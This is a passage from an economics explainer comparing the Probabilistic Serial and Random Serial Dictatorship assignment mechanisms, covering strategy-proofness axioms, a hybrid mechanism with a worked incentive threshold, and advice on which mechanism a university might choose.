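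Insisting on strategy-proofness also means giving up either ordinal efficiency or equal treatment of people with the same ranking. *An Axiomatic Approach to Characterizing and Relaxing Strategyproofness of One-sided Matching Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2014) showed that strategy-proofness combines three requirements on what happens when someone swaps two neighbouring items on her list. If the swap changes her lottery, her chance of getting the item she moved up must rise and her chance of getting the item she moved down must fall. The swap must not affect her chances of getting the items ranked above the pair or those ranked below it.

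PS violates only the requirement about the items ranked below the swapped pair. When person 1 swaps b and a in the three-person example, her chance of getting c falls from 1/4 to 1/6, even though she still ranks c last. If her chance of c had stayed the same, the swap would only have replaced some of her chance of b with a chance of a, which she likes less. Under RSD, her chance of c stays at 1/6.

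A designer who wants some of the efficiency of PS with less incentive to misreport can combine it with RSD. *Hybrid Mechanisms*, also by Mennle and Seuken, explores such combinations. Suppose the designer collects the rankings first and then uses PS with probability β and RSD otherwise. Person 1's misreport is worth 0.80 under both mechanisms, while the truth is worth 0.75 under PS and 0.83 under RSD. She should tell the truth if β is at most 0.4. If she valued a at 0.99 instead of 0.9, β could be at most 0.04, so a hybrid does least to deter misreports by people who are almost indifferent between their top choices.

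The need to protect unsophisticated people is therefore a strong argument against the Boston mechanism but a weaker one against PS, which guarantees honest people at least an equal chance of every item. RSD gives them the same guarantee, leaves nothing to gain by misreporting, and is easier to explain. With many copies of each item, a designer gives up little by choosing RSD. With only a few unique items, PS may be noticeably more efficient, but Ekici and Kesten's warning also applies most strongly in that case. A university in that position should choose PS only if it remains more efficient than RSD with the rankings students actually submit under each mechanism.
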